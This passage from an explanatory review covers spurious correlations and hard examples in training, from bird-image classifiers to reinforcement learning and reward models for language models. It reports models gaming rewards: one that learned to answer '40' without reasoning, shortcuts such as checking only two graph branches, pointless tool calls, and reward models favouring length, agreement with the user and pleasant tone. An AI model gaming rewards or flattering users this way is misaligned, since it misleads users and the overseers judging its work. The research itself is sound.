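| 99.8% | 2 | 50 |

With small steps, the network can settle near 95% and then memorise the exceptions. A large step can carry it past that point, where the conflicting images produce a strong gradient in the opposite direction. The study proves that the ratio of the two groups' losses grows without limit as the outputs of such a network grow.

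The experimental support for this mechanism is mainly a correlation. Networks ended with better accuracy on the unbiased test data if conflicting images had made up a larger share of the loss at some point in training. Barsbey and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism is far from a complete account of training.

On photographs from CIFAR and ImageNet, standard datasets with no deliberately added spurious feature, networks trained with larger learning rates also based their predictions less on background pixels. This suggests that part of the known benefit of large learning rates comes from reducing reliance on hidden spurious correlations in ordinary data.

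Their theory assumes that the core feature determines every training label. If some labels were wrong, confident mistakes on those examples would also dominate the loss, so a large learning rate might amplify the influence of a mislabelled gull. The theory makes no clear prediction for correctly labelled birds that are hard to classify. Still, trying several learning rates requires group labels only for comparing the results.

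### Controlling reliance with instructions

*FiLoRA* (Chung, Han and colleagues, 2026) lets the user specify which features a model should rely on. The method freezes a pretrained model that handles text together with images or sound, then trains small additions to its weight matrices using a standard technique called LoRA. Each addition is the product of two thin matrices. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, thin matrices of width 8 need 65,536 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million.

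FiLoRA trains several additions per matrix, one for each kind of evidence, such as the meaning of a scene, its visual appearance or its background. A separate component reads the instruction and gives each kind a gate between 0 and 1:

new weights = frozen weights + (gate 1) · (addition 1) + (gate 2) · (addition 2) + …

The instruction "judge the bird and ignore the scenery" might give gates of 0.9 for the bird and 0.2 for the background. During training, the target is the true label if the instruction emphasises core evidence, and the label that the spurious feature suggests if the instruction emphasises spurious evidence. On Waterbirds, the pelican in a forest would have the label "waterbird" under the first kind of instruction and "landbird" under the second.

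Chung and colleagues tested the method on two tasks, predicting film genres from plots and posters and identifying emotions in recordings of actors. They measured reliance by calculating how much a small change in each gate changes the log-probability of the answer.

| Instruction | Sensitivity to core gates | Sensitivity to spurious gates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus on core evidence | 0.184 | 0.071 | 2.59 |
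| Neutral | 0.112 | 0.098 | 1.14 |
| Ignore core evidence | 0.069 | 0.153 | 0.45 |

Paraphrased instructions gave similar results. The ratio was 2.47 when the researchers grouped the additions by kind of evidence, but only 1.08 when they grouped them at random.

This measure covers only the trained additions, and the frozen model may still use the poster's colours through its own weights. A more direct test removed spurious features from the inputs. FiLoRA's predictions changed less than those of models with full fine-tuning, ordinary LoRA or instructions in the prompt alone, and its performance declined more gradually as more of these features were removed.

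The method requires someone to know the spurious feature and make a second set of labels from it, so it can't discover unknown spurious features. Chung and colleagues say that the task stays the same under every instruction, but because the training targets change with the instruction, one could also say that the model learns two tasks and the instruction selects one. The paper's main results don't include worst-group accuracy, which makes the method hard to compare with last-layer retraining. The method adds no new information for hard examples, because an instruction to look at the bird doesn't make a blurred bird any clearer.

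### Two older ideas

Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, needs training data from several sources in which the spurious correlation varies in strength. It tries to learn a representation for which the same last layer is best in every source. Suppose backgrounds match birds in 95% of one photographer's pictures and 80% of another's. The background should then shift the log-odds by log 19 ≈ 2.9 for the first photographer and log 4 ≈ 1.4 for the second. This difference shows that the background is unreliable. If the rate were 95% for both photographers, the method could not detect the problem.

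The idea was influential, but it didn't become a standard remedy. In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that carefully tuned ordinary training did about as well as this and other methods for handling changed data on a range of image benchmarks. The method can also go wrong when the sources differ in hardness. If one photographer's birds are blurrier, the best weight on plumage may differ between the sources too.

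OccamNets, from 2022, built a preference for simple hypotheses into the architecture. The network stops at an early layer when that layer is enough to produce an answer, and it uses as few parts of the image as it can. This helps if a biased network uses more of the image than it needs, but a spurious cue such as a patch of water is also small and simple. Neither method is among the dozen that Jo and colleagues compared in 2026.

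### Curricula, longer training and early stopping

A curriculum presents training examples in a chosen order, usually from easy to hard. This can help a network learn the outlines of common birds before it sees half-hidden ones. But on biased data, the easiest images are mostly bias-aligned. If the first stage contains only gulls on the ocean and grouse in forests, the background always matches the bird, and the network's confidence in that cue can pass 95% before it sees a pelican in a forest. The engineer should therefore rank the images by how hard the bird is to recognise and include every group from the start. The schedule used by Han and colleagues avoids an easy first stage by starting with all the data and moving towards examples that the biased models can't explain.

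Longer training gives a network more time to learn complex features. *Complexity Matters* calculates how much a spurious feature slows this down. Once the network has learned to use it, the gradient for the core feature shrinks by a factor of

4 · *a* · (1 − *a*)

compared with training without the correlation. The factor is 0.19 with 95% aligned images and 0.04 with 99%, so the same progress would take roughly 5 and 25 times as many steps if the gradient stayed at that level. On a fixed dataset, the network may memorise the exceptions long before then.

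Early stopping can therefore help with a spurious feature but harm hard examples. Once the network has memorised the few pelicans in forests, giving small groups extra weight no longer matters, and stopping early prevents that memorising. Sagawa and colleagues found that Group DRO did better on the worst group of Waterbirds when they stopped it early. But stopping early also keeps the network from learning what it would learn late, such as how to tell a half-hidden merganser from a grouse. Bell and Sagun found that the gap between easy and hard subsets was widest partway through training.

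In ordinary training, early stopping harms both kinds of example. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped ordinary training early on Waterbirds, the network had very low accuracy on the worst group because it had so far learned little except the background. Bombari and Mondelli note that early stopping is connected to a penalty on large weights, and in their regression model this penalty increases reliance on the spurious feature.

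Wrong labels are a reason to stop training early in either case, because networks tend to fit them late. An engineer whose data has both wrong labels and birds that are hard to classify can correct the labels first and then train for longer. If she has enough validation images, she can save a copy of the network every few epochs and test each copy separately on sharp and blurred birds on each background. The best epoch for sharp pelicans in forests may come well before the best one for blurred grebes.

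## Hard problems and spurious cues in the post-training of language models

A network that misclassified a photograph of a pelican could still learn from the photograph's correct label. Much of the post-training of language models, which follows pretraining on large amounts of text, provides no such answer to learn from. In reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the model writes its own solutions, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. If every attempt at a problem fails, the model has no successful solution to learn from.

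### Why a hard problem can give no gradient

A common algorithm is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation. It takes four steps for each problem:

1. Let the model write a group of solutions, often eight. The model picks each word at random according to its probabilities, so the solutions differ.
2. Give each solution a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Turn each reward into an advantage, which compares the solution with the rest of its group.
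4. Adjust the weights to make solutions with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

The formula for step 3 is

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If one solution in eight is right, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875) ≈ 0.33. The right solution gets an advantage of 0.875/0.33 ≈ 2.65, and each wrong one gets −0.125/0.33 ≈ −0.38.

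| Right solutions out of 8 | Advantage of each right solution | Advantage of each wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

When all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages and the gradient from the rewards are zero. This is also true in versions of the algorithm that don't divide by the standard deviation.

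Groups with no correct solution are common when problems are hard. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight attempts contains at least one success with probability 1 − 0.99⁸, or 7.7%, so the model needs about 13 groups, on average, to get a success. At a success rate of 50%, more than 99% of groups contain both right and wrong solutions.

A hard example therefore has the opposite effect here than in a classifier. A misclassified pelican has a large loss and pushes the network with a force near 1, while a problem that the model never solves exerts no force. Giving the problem 62 times the weight doesn't help, because the force is still zero.

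Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) report in *POPE* that a model with 4 billion parameters solved fewer than half of the problems in a large maths collection, even with 32 attempts at each.

### Adding easier problems

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied a task their model never solved at first. The model is given a list of connections that form a star, with ten branches of ten nodes each, and must write out the path from the centre to a given tip. The task needs no outside knowledge, and its difficulty is easy to change.

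Ordinary reinforcement learning and three methods meant for rare rewards all stayed at a success rate of zero. The first of the three methods scores each step of a solution by continuing several times from before and after the step and comparing the success rates. The second does the same with continuations from a different model. The third encourages variety by rewarding the model for getting at least one of several solutions right. Scoring the steps didn't help, because when the success rate is zero both before and after a step, the difference is also zero.

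Prakash and Buvanesh then gave the second method a helper model that could already solve the hard graphs 65% or 85% of the time. The helper provided a usable signal for about 50% or 60% of the steps, but the model being trained often ended up repeating the same characters. They suspect that the helper's way of solving the problem was too different from the model's own.

Adding an equal number of graphs with five branches of five nodes solved the problem without changing the algorithm. The skill evidently transfers between graph sizes, since the 65% helper had trained only on these smaller graphs.

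Some of the easier graphs did not work. The model learned to check two branches and then answer when the easier graphs had two branches, and to look up the answer directly in the list of connections when their branches had only two nodes. In both cases it solved only the easy half of the training set. Checking two branches out of ten should still find the right one about a fifth of the time, so the model probably also made mistakes following the longer branches. A mixture of all four kinds of graph also worked, so Prakash and Buvanesh recommend including every available level of difficulty.

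### Starting from a partial solution

Qu and colleagues found that easier problems did harm in mathematics. They collected 256 hard problems on which their model had failed in all of 128 attempts, and trained with and without easy problems. They also tested a remedy of their own, which gives the model the beginning of a human-written solution:

1. Cut the solution at several evenly spaced points and find the shortest beginning from which the model succeeds at least once. If none works, use a random beginning shorter than a quarter of the solution.
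2. Add this beginning to the problem, with an instruction to study it and complete the solution.
3. Train on equal numbers of problems with and without this guidance. Reward only what the model writes, and never train it to reproduce the human text.

The table gives success rates. AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions that the model did not train on.

| Training problems | Hard problems, one attempt | Hard problems, 16 attempts | AIME 2025, one attempt | HMMT 2025, one attempt |
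|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% | 29.1% |
| Hard | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% | 31.0% |
| Hard, with guidance | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% | 37.8% |
| Hard and 256 easy | 8.2% | 23.8% | 57.2% | 37.2% |
| Hard, with guidance, and 256 easy | 14.3% | 38.9% | 58.8% | 38.1% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% | 61.9% | 37.0% |
| Hard, with guidance, and 1,000 easy | 14.0% | 36.4% | 62.0% | 40.5% |

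The first row shows that the model's chance of solving these hard problems was slightly above zero, which explains how ordinary training on them could work at all.

Adding 1,000 easy problems without guidance cut success on the hard problems from 13.6% to 2.2%. Qu and colleagues attribute this to interference, in which training keeps improving the model on problems where it already gets rewards and holds back progress on the rest. Dilution may explain part of the drop, because hard problems made up only a fifth of that training set. Guidance prevented most of the loss. On the AIME competition, however, the easy problems helped more than the guidance did.

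The two papers' results on easy problems are compatible if the effect of easy problems depends on whether they need the same skills as the hard ones. A graph with five branches requires the same procedure as one with ten, but an easy algebra problem may not help at all with a hard geometry problem. When Qu and colleagues trained on pairs of one hard and one easy problem, an unrelated easy problem slowed learning on the hard one much more than a related one did.

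Qu and colleagues suggest that practice with guidance helps the model solve problems without it because the model often restates and re-examines the given steps, so it gets rewarded for using ideas that it could also have reached unaided. To test this, they told the model not to repeat or mention any of the partial solution. Success on guided problems rose, but success on the same problems without guidance fell. The result supports their explanation, although the new instruction may have changed other aspects of the solutions.

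Using the human solutions as ordinary training examples left the model with only 2.0% on the hard problems and lowered its AIME score from 48.1% to 33.9%. Bonuses for more random word choices didn't make more hard problems solvable either, and they made the model's output increasingly random.

### Filtering by success rate

Another response, which takes less compute, is to leave out the problems that the model can't solve. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tests this on three models, using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The study divided the problems in a standard training set by how often each model solved them in eight attempts before training, and then trained the model on each part separately. The scores are averages over five maths benchmarks.

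| Training problems | Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | Qwen, 7 billion | DeepSeek, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9 | 36.1 | 21.3 |
| All | 37.6 | 46.7 | 20.8 |
| Solved in all eight attempts | 33.6 | 43.0 | 20.8 |
| Solved at least once | 38.1 | 47.6 | 21.3 |
| Never solved | 31.9 | 35.5 | 19.7 |

The paper's definitions differ on whether "solved at least once" includes the problems solved every time. Either way, leaving the unsolved problems out of the training set did not make the models worse, so filtering them out can save computation.

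The evidence that filtering also improves accuracy is weak. The gain over training on all problems is at most one point. One of the five benchmarks has only 30 questions, so one more right answer there adds 0.67 points to the average, and both Qwen models got one more right after filtering. For the small model trained on all problems, the paper reports a different score, 36.7, in another table, and the two scores differ by more than the supposed gain.

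Even problems of similar difficulty can have very different effects. In a further experiment, the small model trained on one problem at a time, with ten problems from each level. The average benchmark score was 35.1 after training on a problem the model always solved, 35.5 after one it sometimes solved, and 32.6 after one it had never solved. In the last group, scores ranged from 26.0 to 39.8. Three of these ten problems never produced a reward and left the model almost unchanged. Two made it clearly worse than before training, and the best one improved it more than training on the whole dataset did.

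Hard problems can do harm when the model gets them right by accident. A model that fails to solve a geometry problem may still guess the right number, and if its other seven attempts are wrong, the guess gets an advantage of 2.65. In one run, training rewarded the model for answering 40 without any reasoning. Over 58 steps, its average response shrank from 511 tokens (words or parts of words) to 46, and its accuracy on a set of 500 maths problems fell from 65% to 48%.

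Other problems look hard because correct answers are marked wrong. In one, a man buys pills for 14 days, but the answer key has the cost for a single day. In another, the key has 18 and the model writes 18.00. The wrong key is like a gull labelled "landbird", but here the model gets a reward only if it gives the same wrong answer. People should check the answers to unsolved problems before using more computation on them.

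The study also rewrote the unsolved problems instead of discarding them. Each rewritten problem hides one number from the original question, gives the original answer and asks for the hidden number. The small model averaged 36.9 after training on these reversed problems, compared with 31.9 after training on the originals. The rewriting produces several new problems from each original, so some of the gain may come from having more data.

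### What the hardest problems strengthen

The study used a sparse autoencoder to see what changed inside the models. This auxiliary network describes a model's internal activity as a combination of a few active features out of many thousands. The study then tracked how strongly and selectively each feature responded to words associated with reasoning.

Training on problems of medium difficulty strengthened features for words such as "multiplying" and "substituting". Training on the hardest problems strengthened one feature for connecting words such as "therefore" and "so", and another for the word "is". Both features weakened during training on easier problems. The study concludes that the hardest problems tend to reinforce filler that makes text look like reasoning.

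This is suggestive, but it rests on a few features that the researchers chose as representative. Training on the hardest problems also produced 35 new features of its own, compared with five for easy problems and four for medium ones. Some of the 35 respond to words such as "implies" and "assume", which have a real role in proofs, and the researchers consider most of the others statistical accidents. The filler is supposed to explain why responses grow longer, but in the run with the bare answer they shrank to one-eleventh of their length. The paper doesn't show that suppressing the filler features would restore accuracy, and all its experiments are in mathematics.

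### Tool calls triggered by a cue

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to rely on a spurious feature of the prompt. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, trained a model that could search the web or run Python code. The training set had 500 factual questions, which usually benefit from a search, and 500 maths problems, which usually benefit from Python. They added a cue to every factual question, such as a made-up web-index label or an instruction to put the final answer between tags. The cue contained no information about whether a search was necessary.

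They then tested the model on maths problems, each with and without the cue. The web-index label raised the share of searches from 2.7% to 22.6% on difficult problems and from 0.9% to 40.1% on school problems. Accuracy on the school problems was 83.0% with the label and 84.4% without it, so anyone who checked only the answers would probably have missed the change. Training doesn't penalise pointless searches either, because a solution that includes one still gets the full reward if its answer is right.

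Yang and colleagues next varied how often the cue appeared with a factual question, using the instruction about tags. The last two columns show how many percentage points the cue added to the share of searches.

| Cued training questions that were factual | Difficult maths | School maths |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +21.7 | +9.5 |
| 90% | +12.1 | +9.0 |
| 80% | +11.7 | +8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | +1.4 | 0.0 |
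| 50% | +2.1 | +0.7 |

Models trained without any cue showed differences of up to about two points, so the values at 70% and below are probably noise. The effect at 80% is well above that. But each row comes from a single run of 30 training steps on one model with 7 billion parameters, so the threshold could be different for another cue or model.

Attaching cues that suggested programming, such as the header of a code notebook, to the maths problems did not have a similar effect. The researchers point out that the model improved steadily on the factual questions during training but hardly at all on the maths. This fits the way advantages work, because if solutions that use Python succeed no more often than the others, training doesn't reinforce the use of Python, and the cue has nothing to become associated with. Programming cues attached to factual questions raised searches by at most 3.5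 points, so a cue also seems to need to be related in meaning to the tool. But there were only two tools and two kinds of task, so other differences between them could explain part of the result.

To remove the shortcut, Yang and colleagues added a penalty for each unnecessary tool call. A second language model sees the question, the tool and the input to the tool, and judges whether a competent model could answer correctly without that tool. The reward becomes

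total reward = (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (number of unnecessary calls)

With this reward, no cue raised the share of searches by more than 0.3 points, and accuracy on maths problems was about the same as or better than in training without cues. The published results for the penalty cover only maths, where the model should hardly ever search, so they don't show whether it still searched when a factual question required it.

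### Length and formatting in reward models

Many tasks, such as giving advice, have no answer that a program can check. Developers often train a reward model for them instead, using pairs of responses in which people have marked the better one. The reward model gives each response a number *r*, and training minimises

loss = −log σ(*r* of the chosen response − *r* of the rejected response)

where σ turns the difference, called the margin, into a probability. This is the same loss as for a classifier with two classes, and it has the same weakness. If people chose the longer response in 80% of the pairs, perhaps because good answers often contain more detail, the reward model can lower its loss by rewarding length. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, list agreement with the user and a pleasant tone as other features that reward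 models learn to use in place of quality.

A spurious cue can do more harm in a reward model than in a bird classifier. The classifier sees a pelican in a forest only when someone photographs one, whereas developers train a language model to produce whatever the reward model scores highly. If the reward model overvalues length, the language model learns to write long answers even when the extra text adds nothing.

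Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, look for such shortcuts with counterfactual examples. Fixed rules rewrite the chosen response with different formatting, tone or wordiness while keeping its content. If the margin changes a lot, the reward model's preference depends on the surface of the response, and the pair gets less weight:

weight = the larger of 0.1 and 1 − (average change in margin + penalty for reversed preferences)

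If removing the bullet points from a response lowers its margin from 1.0 to 0.7, the pair's weight is 0.7. A fall from 0.5 to −0.2 reverses the preference, so the weight is at most 0.3. The method recalculates the weights throughout training and uses the rewritten responses only for this test. The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench, a benchmark of paired responses. In its hard part, surface features are a less reliable guide to quality.

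| Reward model and training | Easy | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, ordinary | 91.3% | 41.3% | 69.0% |
| 4 billion, weights fixed before training | 88.7% | 38.5% | 66.4% |
| 4 billion, weights updated during training | 91.1% | 50.0% | 73.1% |
| 8 billion, ordinary | 90.3% | 49.8% | 72.2% |
| 8 billion, weights updated during training | 90.4% | 54.4% | 74.2% |

Guessing between two responses would be right 50% of the time. The ordinary small model scored 41.3%, so it preferred the worse response more often than not, as one would expect if style misled it. The correction raised its accuracy only to the level of guessing, so it removed a bias without making the model good at recognising the better response in these pairs.

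Fixed weights did harm because a reward model that hasn't trained on preferences hasn't learned the shortcuts. Its sensitivity to a rewrite at that stage is a poor predictor of which pairs will cause problems later.

A weakness of the formula is that it measures the change in margin in absolute terms. If a rewrite lowers a margin from 10 to 9, the preference is still secure, but the weight falls to the minimum of 0.1. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may sometimes alter a response's content, and that they rewrite only the chosen responses.

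Ye and colleagues instead change the loss so that the reward depends less on features that someone has listed in advance, such as length or a tone score from another language model. Their method, PRISM, makes two changes:

- It subtracts a number from the margin before computing the loss. The number is largest when the two responses have similar lengths, tones and other listed features.
- It adds a penalty equal to the squared correlation, within each batch, between the reward and each listed feature.

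Suppose the margin is 1. If the two responses are equally long and the method subtracts 1, the probability is σ(0) = 0.5 and the pair has a weight of 0.5 in the gradient. If their lengths are so different that the method subtracts almost nothing, the probability is σ(1) = 0.73 and the weight is 0.27. The reward model therefore learns more from pairs in which length can't explain the choice. The correlation penalty is cruder because, if better answers to some kind of question need more words, it also discourages the reward model from giving those answers higher rewards.

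Ye and colleagues report that PRISM improved accuracy on several kinds of preference data that differed from the training data, and that language models trained with the corrected rewards relied less on shortcuts. Unlike the weighting method of Liu and colleagues, PRISM doesn't need rewritten responses, but neither method can correct for a feature that nobody thought to include.

### Why the remedies are not interchangeable

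Filtering by success rate doesn't remove a spurious cue, because the model can solve a question while relying on the cue. Filtering can even strengthen the correlation. Suppose 100 training questions contain the cue, 70 of them factual and 30 maths problems. If the model never solves 15 of the maths problems and a filter removes them, 82% of the remaining cued questions (70 of 85) are factual. In the experiments on tool use, the shortcut was absent at 70% and clearly present at 80%.

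Leaving the unsolved problems in the training set may not stop the model from associating the cue with the tool, because those problems produce no gradient. The association depends on the share of factual questions among the problems that still produce both right and wrong solutions. To break the correlation, an engineer therefore needs counterexamples that the model can sometimes solve.

Counterfactual pairs, by contrast, can correct for a spurious cue but don't help the model learn from problems it always fails. An engineer can copy a question with the cue added or removed, much as she put the same bird on different backgrounds, and train on both versions so that the cue no longer helps predict the answer. But if the model fails all eight attempts at a hard geometry problem with the cue and all eight without it, she has two groups with no gradient instead of one. The model needs a related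 problem that it can solve, or part of a solution to the hard one.

A penalty for unnecessary tool calls produces a gradient even on unsolved problems, but not a helpful one. If all eight solutions are wrong and one of them contains an unnecessary search, the rewards are −0.5 for that solution and 0 for the others. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of −2.65 and +0.38. The model learns to search less on this problem, but not how to solve it. If the judge was mistaken and the search was a step towards the answer, training makes success even less likely.

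Remedies for hard problems can also introduce shortcuts. Checking only two branches worked reliably on the easy graphs but was useless on the hard ones. A partial solution can become a cue too, if the model learns to succeed only when given one. In the version of guided training where the model was instructed not to repeat the given steps, it moved toward this dependence, doing better on guided problems but worse on the same problems without guidance.
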